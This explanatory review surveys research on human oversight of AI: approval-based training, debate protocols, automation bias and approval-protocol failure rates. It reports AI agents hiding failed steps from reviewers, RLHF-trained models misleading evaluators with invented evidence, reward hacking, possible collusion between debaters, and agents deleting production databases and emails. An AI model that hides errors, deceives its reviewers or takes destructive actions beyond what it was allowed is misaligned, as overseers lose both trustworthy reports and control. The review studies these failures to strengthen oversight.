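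The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA another 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses another r. When there is no mention of CUDA in the log, the reviewer assigns probability h to a hidden failure and 1 − h to the agent never having tried. The reviewer therefore values such a log at 1 − h × (5 + r) points.

The table shows the average values for r = 5 in two situations. In one, CUDA installs successfully half the time and the reviewer is trusting (h = 0.1). In the other, it installs successfully a fifth of the time and the reviewer is suspicious (h = 0.6).

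| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value, trusting case | Apparent value, trusting case | True value, suspicious case | Apparent value, suspicious case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −1 | **−1** |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 1 | **5.5** | −5 | −1.8 |
| Stops | 1 | 0 | **1** | −5 |

When the reviewer is trusting, the agent should log its errors, but training selects for hiding them because that looks better to the reviewer. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the AI leads the reviewer to overestimate it more than the best policy would, and also looks better overall than that policy. As long as CUDA is worth trying, hiding errors looks better whenever h is below 5 / (5 + r), which is 0.5 here. The more the reviewer dislikes hidden errors, the less suspicion it takes to prevent the agent from hiding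 them.

A reviewer's suspicion can also make the agent behave worse. In the other case, CUDA will probably fail to install, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But the reviewer would probably take the short log as a sign of a hidden failure. Training therefore favors a wasteful attempt to install CUDA with a full log, which at least shows that the agent is hiding nothing. This is called overjustification: the AI's behavior has less true value, but the reviewer underestimates that value by less.

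If CUDA's chance of success is above zero but less than a third, ordinary training doesn't lead to the right policy, however suspicious the reviewer is. Hiding errors always looks better to the reviewer than stopping, because its failures leave the same log as stopping and its occasional successes are visible.

Lang and colleagues prove that these failures extend beyond the example. If each sequence of events always produces the same log, and training with unlimited data selects an inferior policy over the best one, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

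### Does training on approval mislead real people?

The best-known experiment is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to judge answers the models gave before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the text. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

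| Task | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model made for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Reviewers spent slightly longer on each program after the model was trained, 558 seconds compared with 540, so they were not trying less hard. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. On the programming task, some of its wrong programs passed every test that a reviewer wrote. Wen and colleagues had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, to imitate what hurried reviewers check.

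Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs may explain much of this. In the reading task, the training code cut each text to 482 tokens (word fragments), although the texts average about 5,000, so the model usually could not have known the answer. The reward model didn't see the text at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

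They repaired these faults in the version with the general reward model and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy then rose along with the reward. But the original decline in accuracy did not return when they put the faults back into the new set-up, so the newer model or its reasoning must account for part of the difference. They did not repeat the tests with people. The original team replied that they had deliberately withheld the text from the reward model, because people with little time can't check a long text either.

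The critique undermines the claim that ordinary training led the reviewers to accept more wrong answers, but not the finding that they accepted more after training. A reward model that is never given the text is an extreme case of the partial view that Lang and colleagues describe, so the reading experiment illustrates the mechanism better than it measures how common the mechanism is. The criticism applies less to the programming result, since the code cut off only about 30% of the problem descriptions. But with ten reviewers, the rise in their error rate was barely statistically significant.

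*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of an assistant's responses received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48%. In one benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language the paper measured became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). This is evidence that training can increase both ratings and misleading language, but it doesn't show what readers came to believe.

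### Separating what reviewers value from what they believe

A developer who knew what the reviewer believed could take those beliefs into account when interpreting the verdicts. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations, two of them based on the CUDA example. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that used the reviewer's exact beliefs found it in three of the four simulations. They attributed one of those three successes to luck.

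Their model gives the reviewer a probability for every possible sequence of events, which no real person has. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in features, meaning the general properties of a behaviour that matter to them. Three lists of numbers, with one entry per feature, describe each case:

- **λ** is how strongly each feature is really present.
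- **ε** is how strongly the reviewer believes it is present.
- **R** is how much the reviewer values it.

Multiplying the entries feature by feature and adding up the results gives two totals:

**true value = ⟨λ, R⟩ = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …**

**reported value = ⟨ε, R⟩ = ε₁R₁ + ε₂R₂ + …**

Lang and Forré illustrate the idea with a 2017 experiment in which an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The reviewers watched videos and sometimes gave positive feedback because they thought the hand was grasping the ball when it was only in front of it.

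Suppose there are two features, grasping the ball and hovering in front of it, which the reviewer values at 10 and 0. The developer doesn't know these values and has to infer them.

| Video | λ (grasping, hovering) | ε (grasping, hovering) | Reported value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand hovers, seen from the front | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| Hand hovers, seen from the side | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

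Ordinary training credits the first 10 points to hovering, because the hand hovered, whereas a developer who knows ε credits them to grasping. The front view gives the developer no information about the value of hovering, because the reviewer didn't think they saw the hand hover. The side view shows that this value is 0, so the developer can correct the first report from 10 to 0, even though the reviewer still believes that the hand grasped the ball.

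### What the reports cannot settle

With only the front view, hovering could be worth anything. In general, let D be a change to the reviewer's values. The reports can't reveal whether R or R + D is correct if

**⟨ε, D⟩ = 0 for everything the reviewer saw, but ⟨λ, D⟩ ≠ 0 for something the AI could do**

Lang and Forré call the resulting differences in true value the ambiguity. More verdicts on the same material can't reduce it. A belief model is complete if there is no ambiguity, so that the reports determine the true value of every possible behaviour.

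In another of their examples, a reviewer grades four pieces of code. One has a security vulnerability, but the reviewer sees none in any of them. The grades are therefore compatible with any value the reviewer might place on vulnerabilities, even a positive one, so the values inferred from the grades could reward vulnerable code.

Adding a fifth piece, with a vulnerability that the reviewer notices, makes the model complete. Suppose the reviewer gives this piece −15 points and gave 5 points to the otherwise identical piece whose vulnerability they overlooked. A vulnerability must then be worth −20 points, so the developer can lower the earlier grade from 5 to −15.

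The reviewer therefore doesn't have to catch every problem, but must notice each kind at least some of the time. Planted cases could help with this as well as with measuring the miss probability. A developer could include an obvious example of each known danger in the training material, so that the reviewer has a chance to judge it.

### Can anyone know what a reviewer believes?

These corrections depend on knowing ε, and nobody can write down everything a person believes about an AI's behaviour. Lang and Forré concede that developers don't even have a list of the features people use.

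Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a slightly wrong model of the reviewer's beliefs leads to only slightly wrong values. But they also show that, when there is ambiguity, a developer could choose values that fit the feedback perfectly and still end up with a worse policy than by ignoring the reviewer's beliefs.

Lang and Forré relax the requirement with covering. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and reports that the other allows, even if it uses completely different features. If a covering model is also complete, any values that fit the reports will give the right answer, and the developer does not need to know the reviewer's own concepts.

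A broader model is more likely to cover the true one, but it can also leave more questions open. Lang and Forré give an example in which a hand presses a button on a two-by-two grid. The reviewer sees the grid only from below and doesn't care which way round the scene is. A model that treats every position separately, but gives mirrored and rotated scenes the same value, covers the reviewer's beliefs and is complete. Without that restriction, the model still covers the reviewer's beliefs but is no longer complete. A bonus for pressing in one position and an equal penalty in its mirror image would cancel out in every report, because the reviewer can't tell the two positions apart.

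To build a covering model in practice, they propose using a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model the full record of the AI's behaviour and use its internal activity as λ.
2. Get ε from a version of the model that understands only what the reviewer understood.
3. Find the weights that best predict the reviewer's reports from ε.
4. Apply the same weights to λ.

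Step 2 is the difficult one. Lang and Forré call the possibility of constructing ε their "most precarious assumption" and suggest three ways to do it. The simplest is ordinary RLHF, except that during training the reward model is shown only what the reviewer saw. This could work for a hidden error message, but not for a vulnerability in plain view, because a capable model might notice it when a person might not.

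Another option is to tell the model to think like a typical human evaluator, but that may change what it writes without changing its internal activity. Lang and Forré cite research in which a model's internal activity sometimes indicated whether a statement was true even when its output was false. More encouragingly, they also cite a model that learned to predict people's behaviour in experiments, after which its internal activity predicted human brain activity.

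The last suggestion is to use an earlier, less capable version of the same model. It would know less, but there is no particular reason to expect it to make the same mistakes as a person.

Lang and Forré ran no experiments, and recommend starting with simulated reviewers whose beliefs are known exactly. Developers could also ask real reviewers what they think happened each time they give a score. A reviewer who gives 10 points and writes "the hand grasped the ball" has revealed part of ε directly. These reports cover only the features that reviewers think to mention, but they would let a developer check whether a model's version of ε resembles a person's.

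Even a successful version would solve only part of the problem. The method learns what people value and relies on the AI for the facts, so it is useful when developers don't know what people want, such as what tone an answer should take or how to balance speed and caution. But nobody needs to infer that a security vulnerability is bad, and a model that can recognise one reliably enough to supply λ could point it out to the reviewer.

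## Does giving the reviewer AI help correct the reviewer's errors?

Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to help a reviewer judge an AI more capable than the reviewer, often by using AI. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. Researchers in this field usually call the reviewer a judge.

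The main protocols ask different things of the judge:

| Protocol | What the AI does | What the judge must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Points out possible flaws in an answer | Tell a real flaw from an invented one |
| Debate | Two models argue for opposing answers | Find true arguments more persuasive than false ones, at least on average |
| Consultancy | One model argues for an answer and takes questions | See through a one-sided case |
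| Small checks | Supplies the details that the judge asks to test | Carry out most checks correctly |

Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline for debate, and they usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In "open consultancy", the model argues for the answer it would have given anyway, which is closer to how people use AI.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) suggested evaluating a debate design by how accurate the most persuasive answer is. Debate also requires the two models to oppose each other, and Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) warn in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

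### When is a judge better than simple trust?

Suppose that an AI answers two-choice questions and is right with probability q. The judge either accepts its answer or picks the other one. Then:

**judge's accuracy = q × (1 − false alarm probability) + (1 − q) × (1 − miss probability)**

Someone who accepts every answer has no false alarms, misses every error, and is right with probability q. A judge does better than this only if

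**(share of wrong answers caught) / (share of right answers rejected) > q / (1 − q)**

When the AI is right 75% of the time, the judge must be at least three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. When it is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to be 19. The table follows one judge, who catches 60% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, as the AI improves:

| AI's accuracy | Judge's accuracy |
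|---|---|
| 75% | 82.5% |
| 90% | 87% |
| 99% | 89.7% |

This judge stops being useful once the AI is right about 86% of the time, without having become any less careful.

The calculation gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. If the first is 50 times as bad, the same judge is worth using unless the AI is right more than about 99.7% of the time. A judge who lowers overall accuracy can therefore still improve an approval protocol, but not a protocol for getting correct answers.

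### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people could do better than by simply trusting an AI's answers. In Study 1, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5, and answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. When the researchers had asked it the questions directly beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

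People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after the conversation. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted the model's original answers.

The published figures are enough to calculate the judge model's parameters. Each of the 192 people faced one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly, so people caught 37.5% of the wrong answers. Given their overall accuracy, they must also have rejected about 18% of the right answers. The ratio of these two rates is about 2.1, below the 3 they needed.

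Even 72 overstates their skill, because in 20 of those cases the model gave the correct answer during the conversation, and in another four the person seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant, which happened to help. In 40 cases, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies. Recchia and colleagues caution that these approaches would work less well against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

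Half of the participants also read model-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other participants did, and were right more often when the model was wrong. Overall, 73% of their answers were correct, compared with 69% in the other group, but the planned tests found no reliable benefit. Their higher accuracy when the model was wrong comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

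Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found something similar with AI models as judges. Adding an opponent to open consultancy made the judges more accurate when the first model was wrong and less accurate when it was right, with no consistent gain overall. A judge who became more sceptical of everything would show the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues did not see the same loss of accuracy among people, which suggests that hearing both sides may do more than make judges more sceptical in general.

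### Research that confirms the wrong answer

Study 2 gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For a translation into Lojban, one suggestion was to find the exact meaning of "klaku".

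The lists did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without them. Neither group did better than simple trust would have. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be productive, so better guidance might still work.

People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A person who confirms one detail of an answer may become more confident in all of it. The effect persisted in a later group who earned $15 for each correct answer.

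Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Their scores varied much more than those of the group that saw only GPT-4's answer, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4. Two of the ten did better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two did worse than nearly all of them. Seeing the answer may have pulled everyone's scores towards the model's accuracy, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones, but ten people are too few to establish this.

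These results conflict with those of a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the experiment's transcripts in a shorter version of their paper. On general knowledge questions, people whose final answer was right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, and those whose final answer was wrong had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest among people who sent none.

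This suggests a simple strategy in which people answer the questions they know and trust the model on the rest. Someone who knows a fifth of the answers and trusts a model that is right on 75% of the others will score 80%, without detecting any errors in the model's reasoning. The advantage over the model alone disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive, because hard questions could also lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The explanation also does not explain the gains on Bowman's other task, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a long story and could not have known the answers already. Conversation length made no significant difference on that task.

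### Automation bias

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it.

Suppose an AI critic examines a command to delete a database. If the critic reports nothing and the reviewer approves the command without reading it, the reviewer has made an error of omission. If the critic wrongly calls the live database a test copy and the reviewer believes it, even though the command shows otherwise, that is an error of commission. Complacency in monitoring mainly leads to errors of omission, but a reviewer can make an error of commission even while looking at the evidence.

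Some of the strongest measurements come from medicine. Stein reports a randomised trial in which clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Accurate AI predictions raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased predictions came with explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, not significantly different from the result without explanations.

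Bad advice thus hurt about three times as much as good advice helped. If those effects held elsewhere, roughly three-quarters of the AI's advice would have to be good for the help to offset the harm. A developer who measured only the average effect of a mostly accurate assistant could easily miss the harm from its bad advice.

In other studies that Stein reviews, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of their consultations with automated systems. Experts were less vulnerable than novices but not immune. People who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, while following procedures did not give the same protection.

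A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues looked at the wider question of whether people and AI do better together. According to Recchia and colleagues, it covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do worse on decisions and better on creating content. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no average loss when taken alone, so the overall result may not apply to newer systems.

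The breakdown by ability is more relevant to oversight. The combination usually beat both the person and the AI when people were better at the task, but adding the person usually made the result worse when the AI was better. Scalable oversight is meant for the second situation. However, most of these experiments measured the quality of decisions, whereas an overseer might reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy to prevent a disaster.

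The form of the help also matters. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite a 2022 study in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In a 2024 fact-checking study, by contrast, AI explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. A critique can direct the reviewer to something they can check, while an explanation may only make the verdict sound better.

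### Debates before human judges

Earlier experiments gave debate an advantage by hiding information from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), only the debaters could read the science-fiction story, so the debate supplied facts the judge lacked. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single consultant assigned an answer to argue for. Results are less consistent when the judge and the debaters have the same information. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

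*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can correct a judge's existing beliefs. The 507 participants judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing claims, in three short turns each.

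Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the group that read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the group with an assigned consultant. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its rise could be a return towards that level. Two other groups also judged the same claims before and after a debate. Across all three debate groups, weighted by the sizes that the percentages imply, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is harder to attribute to luck.

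An accuracy of 59% on two-choice questions is still low. Several of the weaker AI models in the study were right about 85% of the time or more before seeing any debate, so a person who trusted one of them would have done far better. That comparison is fair if the AI is honest but fallible. If the AI may be trying to deceive, trusting it gives no protection, and a protocol that helps people find the truth while one side argues for a falsehood is more valuable. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no experiment, including this one, that had shown a protocol with human judges beating open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

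When judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of verdicts were this confident. A protocol could act on those verdicts and send the rest for further review. Letting several people vote, with more weight for confident votes, raised accuracy to 65%, while discussing the debate as a group did not improve accuracy.

Replacing the people with AI judges did not reliably help. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Enlarging a panel of identical models from three to seven made no significant difference, as one would expect when reviewers make the same errors.

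Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other games between an overseer and a stronger system to see how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate did best at a given gap, but all four games became less reliable as the gap grew. Recchia and colleagues add that the debate questions did not get harder as the debaters improved. Better judges may have won more often because they already knew the answers.

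### How much judge error can a protocol tolerate?

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to train an AI. In the kind of debate it covers, the models break a claim into smaller claims and pursue one at a time, so a person judges only a small question at the end.

Buhl and colleagues' argument tolerates random errors, which should average out during training. Systematic errors do not average out, and neither do false beliefs in ordinary training on human verdicts. The developer must therefore show that systematic errors stay below some limit. Buhl and colleagues do not know how low that limit should be, and they expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure. The argument also covers only settings where a few mistakes can do little damage, which excludes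 those where a mistake could delete a live database.

Even with a perfect judge, a dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw neither model can find in a practical amount of time. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proposes a protocol to prevent this, in which one model breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. Buhl and colleagues explain that the protocol gives useful answers only if small changes in those probabilities would not change the conclusion.

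A post from UK AISI, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to allow for some systematic errors. It assumes the person is wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, but nobody knows which ones. The debater attacking a claim may then overwrite the person's answers on up to that share of questions, and the claim wins only if its supporting argument survives these changes. This tolerates errors of any kind, provided they are rare.

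A commenter on the post objected that the attacker could overwrite exactly the few answers that a true claim depends on. The protocol might then reject too many true claims to be of much use.

The post itself identifies a more dangerous problem. A person's errors may be rare on everyday questions but common on the questions that debaters choose. If a person is wrong on one everyday question in 1,000, and debaters learn to raise those questions 500 times as often as they normally occur, the person will be wrong half the time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts a similar effect in AI-generated research, where optimisation shifts mistakes towards the kinds that reviewers are least likely to catch.

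Some evidence suggests that debate reduces this pressure. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics problems using an AI judge's scores. A single model trained directly on the scores learned to get high scores without solving the problems, and debate reduced this problem. However, the judge was an AI rather than a person, and mathematics has clearer answers than most decisions an overseer faces.

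In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's protocol, one AI defends a claim and a person tests parts of it. The protocol doesn't rely on persuasion, because a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim whatever the AI says. For example, someone reviewing a conference schedule could pick a requirement at random and compare it with the official records. The person accepts the claim after enough checks pass and rejects it if one fails.

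Suppose that each check would expose a false claim at least half the time if carried out correctly, and that the person requires five passes:

| Chance that the person carries out a check wrongly | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.51⁵ = 3.5% | 0.99⁵ = 95% |
| 5% | 0.55⁵ = 5.0% | 0.95⁵ = 77% |

These figures assume that the AI always answers adequately when its claim is true. More checks would reduce the first risk but give a true claim more chances to fail. The guarantee holds even if the AI adapts to the person's earlier questions, as long as the error rates stay within the assumed limits at every step.

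Splitting a review into smaller checks helps only if each check becomes much easier. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc assumed how difficult the checks would be and did not test any human reviewers. They cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

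## Where does a whole approval protocol fail first?

A dangerous action can get past an approval protocol because nobody sees it, the reviewer approves it, or the rejection comes too late. An event tree, the branching diagram that THERP uses for a single task, can combine these failures.

The tree starts with an agent proposing a dangerous action. Three probabilities determine whether a person stops it:

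- **r** (routing) is the chance that the protocol sends the action to a person.
- **d** (detection) is the chance that the person then recognises the danger and rejects the action.
- **e** (effect) is the chance that the rejection takes effect before the harm is done.

**chance that a person stops the action = r × d × e**

The best available figure for d is 0.136, the share of planted dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers rejected. The values r = 0.5 and e = 0.95 are assumptions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a finding that 68% of 86 deployed systems run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, but that finding doesn't measure the share of their dangerous actions that a person sees.

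With these values, the person stops 0.5 × 0.136 × 0.95, or about 6.5%, of dangerous actions. Out of 1,000:

| What happens | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the action | 1 − r | 500 |
| A person sees it and approves it | r × (1 − d) | 432 |
| A person rejects it too late | r × d × (1 − e) | 3 |
| A person stops it | r × d × e | 65 |

Each stage's probability has to describe the actions that reach that stage. For example, if a guard sends people only the subtlest dangerous actions, a d measured on obvious ones will be too high.

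### The biggest loss is not the best repair

Routing loses the most actions, but perfect routing would raise the stop probability only to 12.9%, because the same inattentive person would approve most of the extra 500 actions they received. Perfect detection would raise it to 47.5%, and perfect effect to 6.8%.

Perfecting a stage divides the stop probability by that stage's current value, so the weakest stage always offers the largest gain. Detection therefore stays at the top as long as r and e are both above 0.136. The ranking does change under other plausible conditions:

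| Conditions | Now | Perfect routing | Perfect detection | Perfect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.5% | 12.9% | **47.5%** | 6.8% |
| Careful reviewer (d = 0.8) | 38% | **76%** | 47.5% | 40% |
| Few dangers reach a person (r = 0.1) | 1.3% | **12.9%** | 9.5% | 1.4% |
| Harm usually comes before the verdict (e = 0.1) | 0.7% | 1.4% | 5% | **6.8%** |

The second row matters most, because the paid testers had little reason to care about the outcome. For developers protecting their own work, d could easily exceed 0.5, which would make routing the weakest stage.

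No developer can perfect a stage, so it is fairer to compare smaller improvements. Raising d from 13.6% to 17%, the testers' rate early in a session, would lift the stop probability to 8.1%. Raising r from 50% to 62.5% would have the same effect, because both rates rise by a quarter. If both are possible, the developer should choose the cheaper one.

### What incidents suggest about the assumptions

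Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 incidents from two public databases. They separated cases where a person took part at each step from cases where the agent led the task. One incident could count under several kinds of failure:

| Failure | Person involved at each step | Agent leads |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
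| Someone could see the failure but had no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person fails | 25 | 17 |

When the agent led, people more often lacked time to act than failed to notice an error. In one case, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS in about nine seconds. In another, an alignment director at Meta watched an agent start to delete her emails and could not stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had deleted more than 200.

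An e of 0.95 would be far too high for these cases. It suits a protocol in which the agent waits for a verdict before acting, but not one in which a person watches a running agent and tries to interrupt it. Some of the failures were also routing failures. At a financial firm, for example, an agent exported 45,000 customer records because there was no approval step before the export.

The counts are weak evidence of how common each failure is, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Conspicuous failures, such as a database vanishing in nine seconds, make the news, but an error that nobody notices can't be recorded as an incident. The true share of undetected failures is probably higher than the counts suggest.

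*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* offers a narrower comparison, based on 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval, which is a routing failure, appeared in 80 reports, and uninformative prompts, which make detection harder, appeared in 31. These figures suggest that routing deserves more attention than the testers' low detection rate implies, but they don't show how many dangerous actions occurred with automatic approval on and how many with it off.

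### How much can the person change?

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies oversight by how much influence the person has. It borrows the oracle machine, a term from computability theory for a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a person.

A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs. The person may also stop the program, but stopping it doesn't count as a different output. This gives three kinds of set-up, which the paper illustrates with software that plans a car journey:

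| Set-up | Real queries | Example | Failures to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The driver takes the suggested route or ignores it | Automation bias, fatigue, lack of courage or authority to stop the system |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The driver picks one of several routes | Confusing or incomplete output, late notice, one biased judgment with no backup |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | The software asks about the trip and adapts its plan | Fatigue, biases that build up, unclear roles, many superficial answers |

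In the theory's terms, the program computes a fixed function under trivial monitoring. Endpoint action is a many-one reduction, in which the program asks one question and returns the answer as its output. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, in which the program can use each answer to decide what to do or ask next.

Twenty yes-or-no questions, fixed in advance, are mathematically equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (about a million) options. Chiodo and colleagues point out that no person could use such a list, so the equivalence does not account for human limits.

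Another limit of the classification is that it describes how much influence a person could have, even if they never use it. For example, if rejecting a coding agent's request ends the task, the approval prompt is trivial monitoring. If the agent responds to a rejection by trying something else, a session with many prompts is involved interaction, even when the user approves everything unread.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the most potential for safety because it gives the person more chances to notice and correct a problem. That is a good argument when the person knows things the system doesn't. But someone whose only job is to prevent the deletion of a live database needs just a veto, and extra questions could tire them before the dangerous one arrives.

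One of the paper's cases is the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if necessary, a task the paper classes as trivial monitoring. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to classify her correctly, and it warned the driver with only 0.2 seconds left. The driver had been looking down since about 6 seconds before the crash.

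For a driver who relied on the warning, e was close to zero. A driver watching the road might have seen the pedestrian without it. An event tree for this crash therefore needs to include both ways the driver could have noticed the pedestrian, through the warning or by watching the road, and show that both failed.

The response to the 2019 Notre-Dame fire, which involved no AI, failed at a later stage. The alarm reached an employee promptly, but the message did not specify where the fire was, and a guard checked the wrong building. More than half an hour passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

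### When fixing one stage damages another

The tree treats r, d and e as separate numbers, but changing one can change the others. If the protocol achieved perfect routing by sending every action to a person, the number of prompts would at least double. If the extra work cut the detection rate d from 0.136 to below 0.068, the person would stop fewer dangerous actions than before. If d fell to about 5%, the testers' detection rate late in a session, the stop probability would drop from 6.5% to 4.75% even with perfect routing.

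*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes slower effects. People who delegate a task get less practice at it and become worse at judging whether the agent did it well. A tired person approves more quickly, and if developers treat those approvals as evidence of success, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Detection then falls further, even if the protocol's rules stay the same.

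An agent's good record can also weaken supervision. Wang and colleagues cite a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system that the driver had used regularly for months. The driver's hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on.

Mitchell and colleagues present an argument but report no trials of their own. Some of the evidence they cite, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, is only distantly related to oversight. The loop from approvals to training is plausible because similar training has increased approval without improving correctness. It is unknown how quickly the loop would lower d in a working product.

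They recommend watching for warning signs, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays constant, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also warn that employers could misuse this data to judge staff, and that reviewers might learn to satisfy the measure without checking more carefully. For example, a reviewer could keep a prompt open for thirty seconds without reading it.

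### A safety case that depended on oversight

Developers write a safety case to show, with evidence and reasoning, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

Part of DeepMind's argument was that ordinary oversight has prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do either. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not that stealthy.

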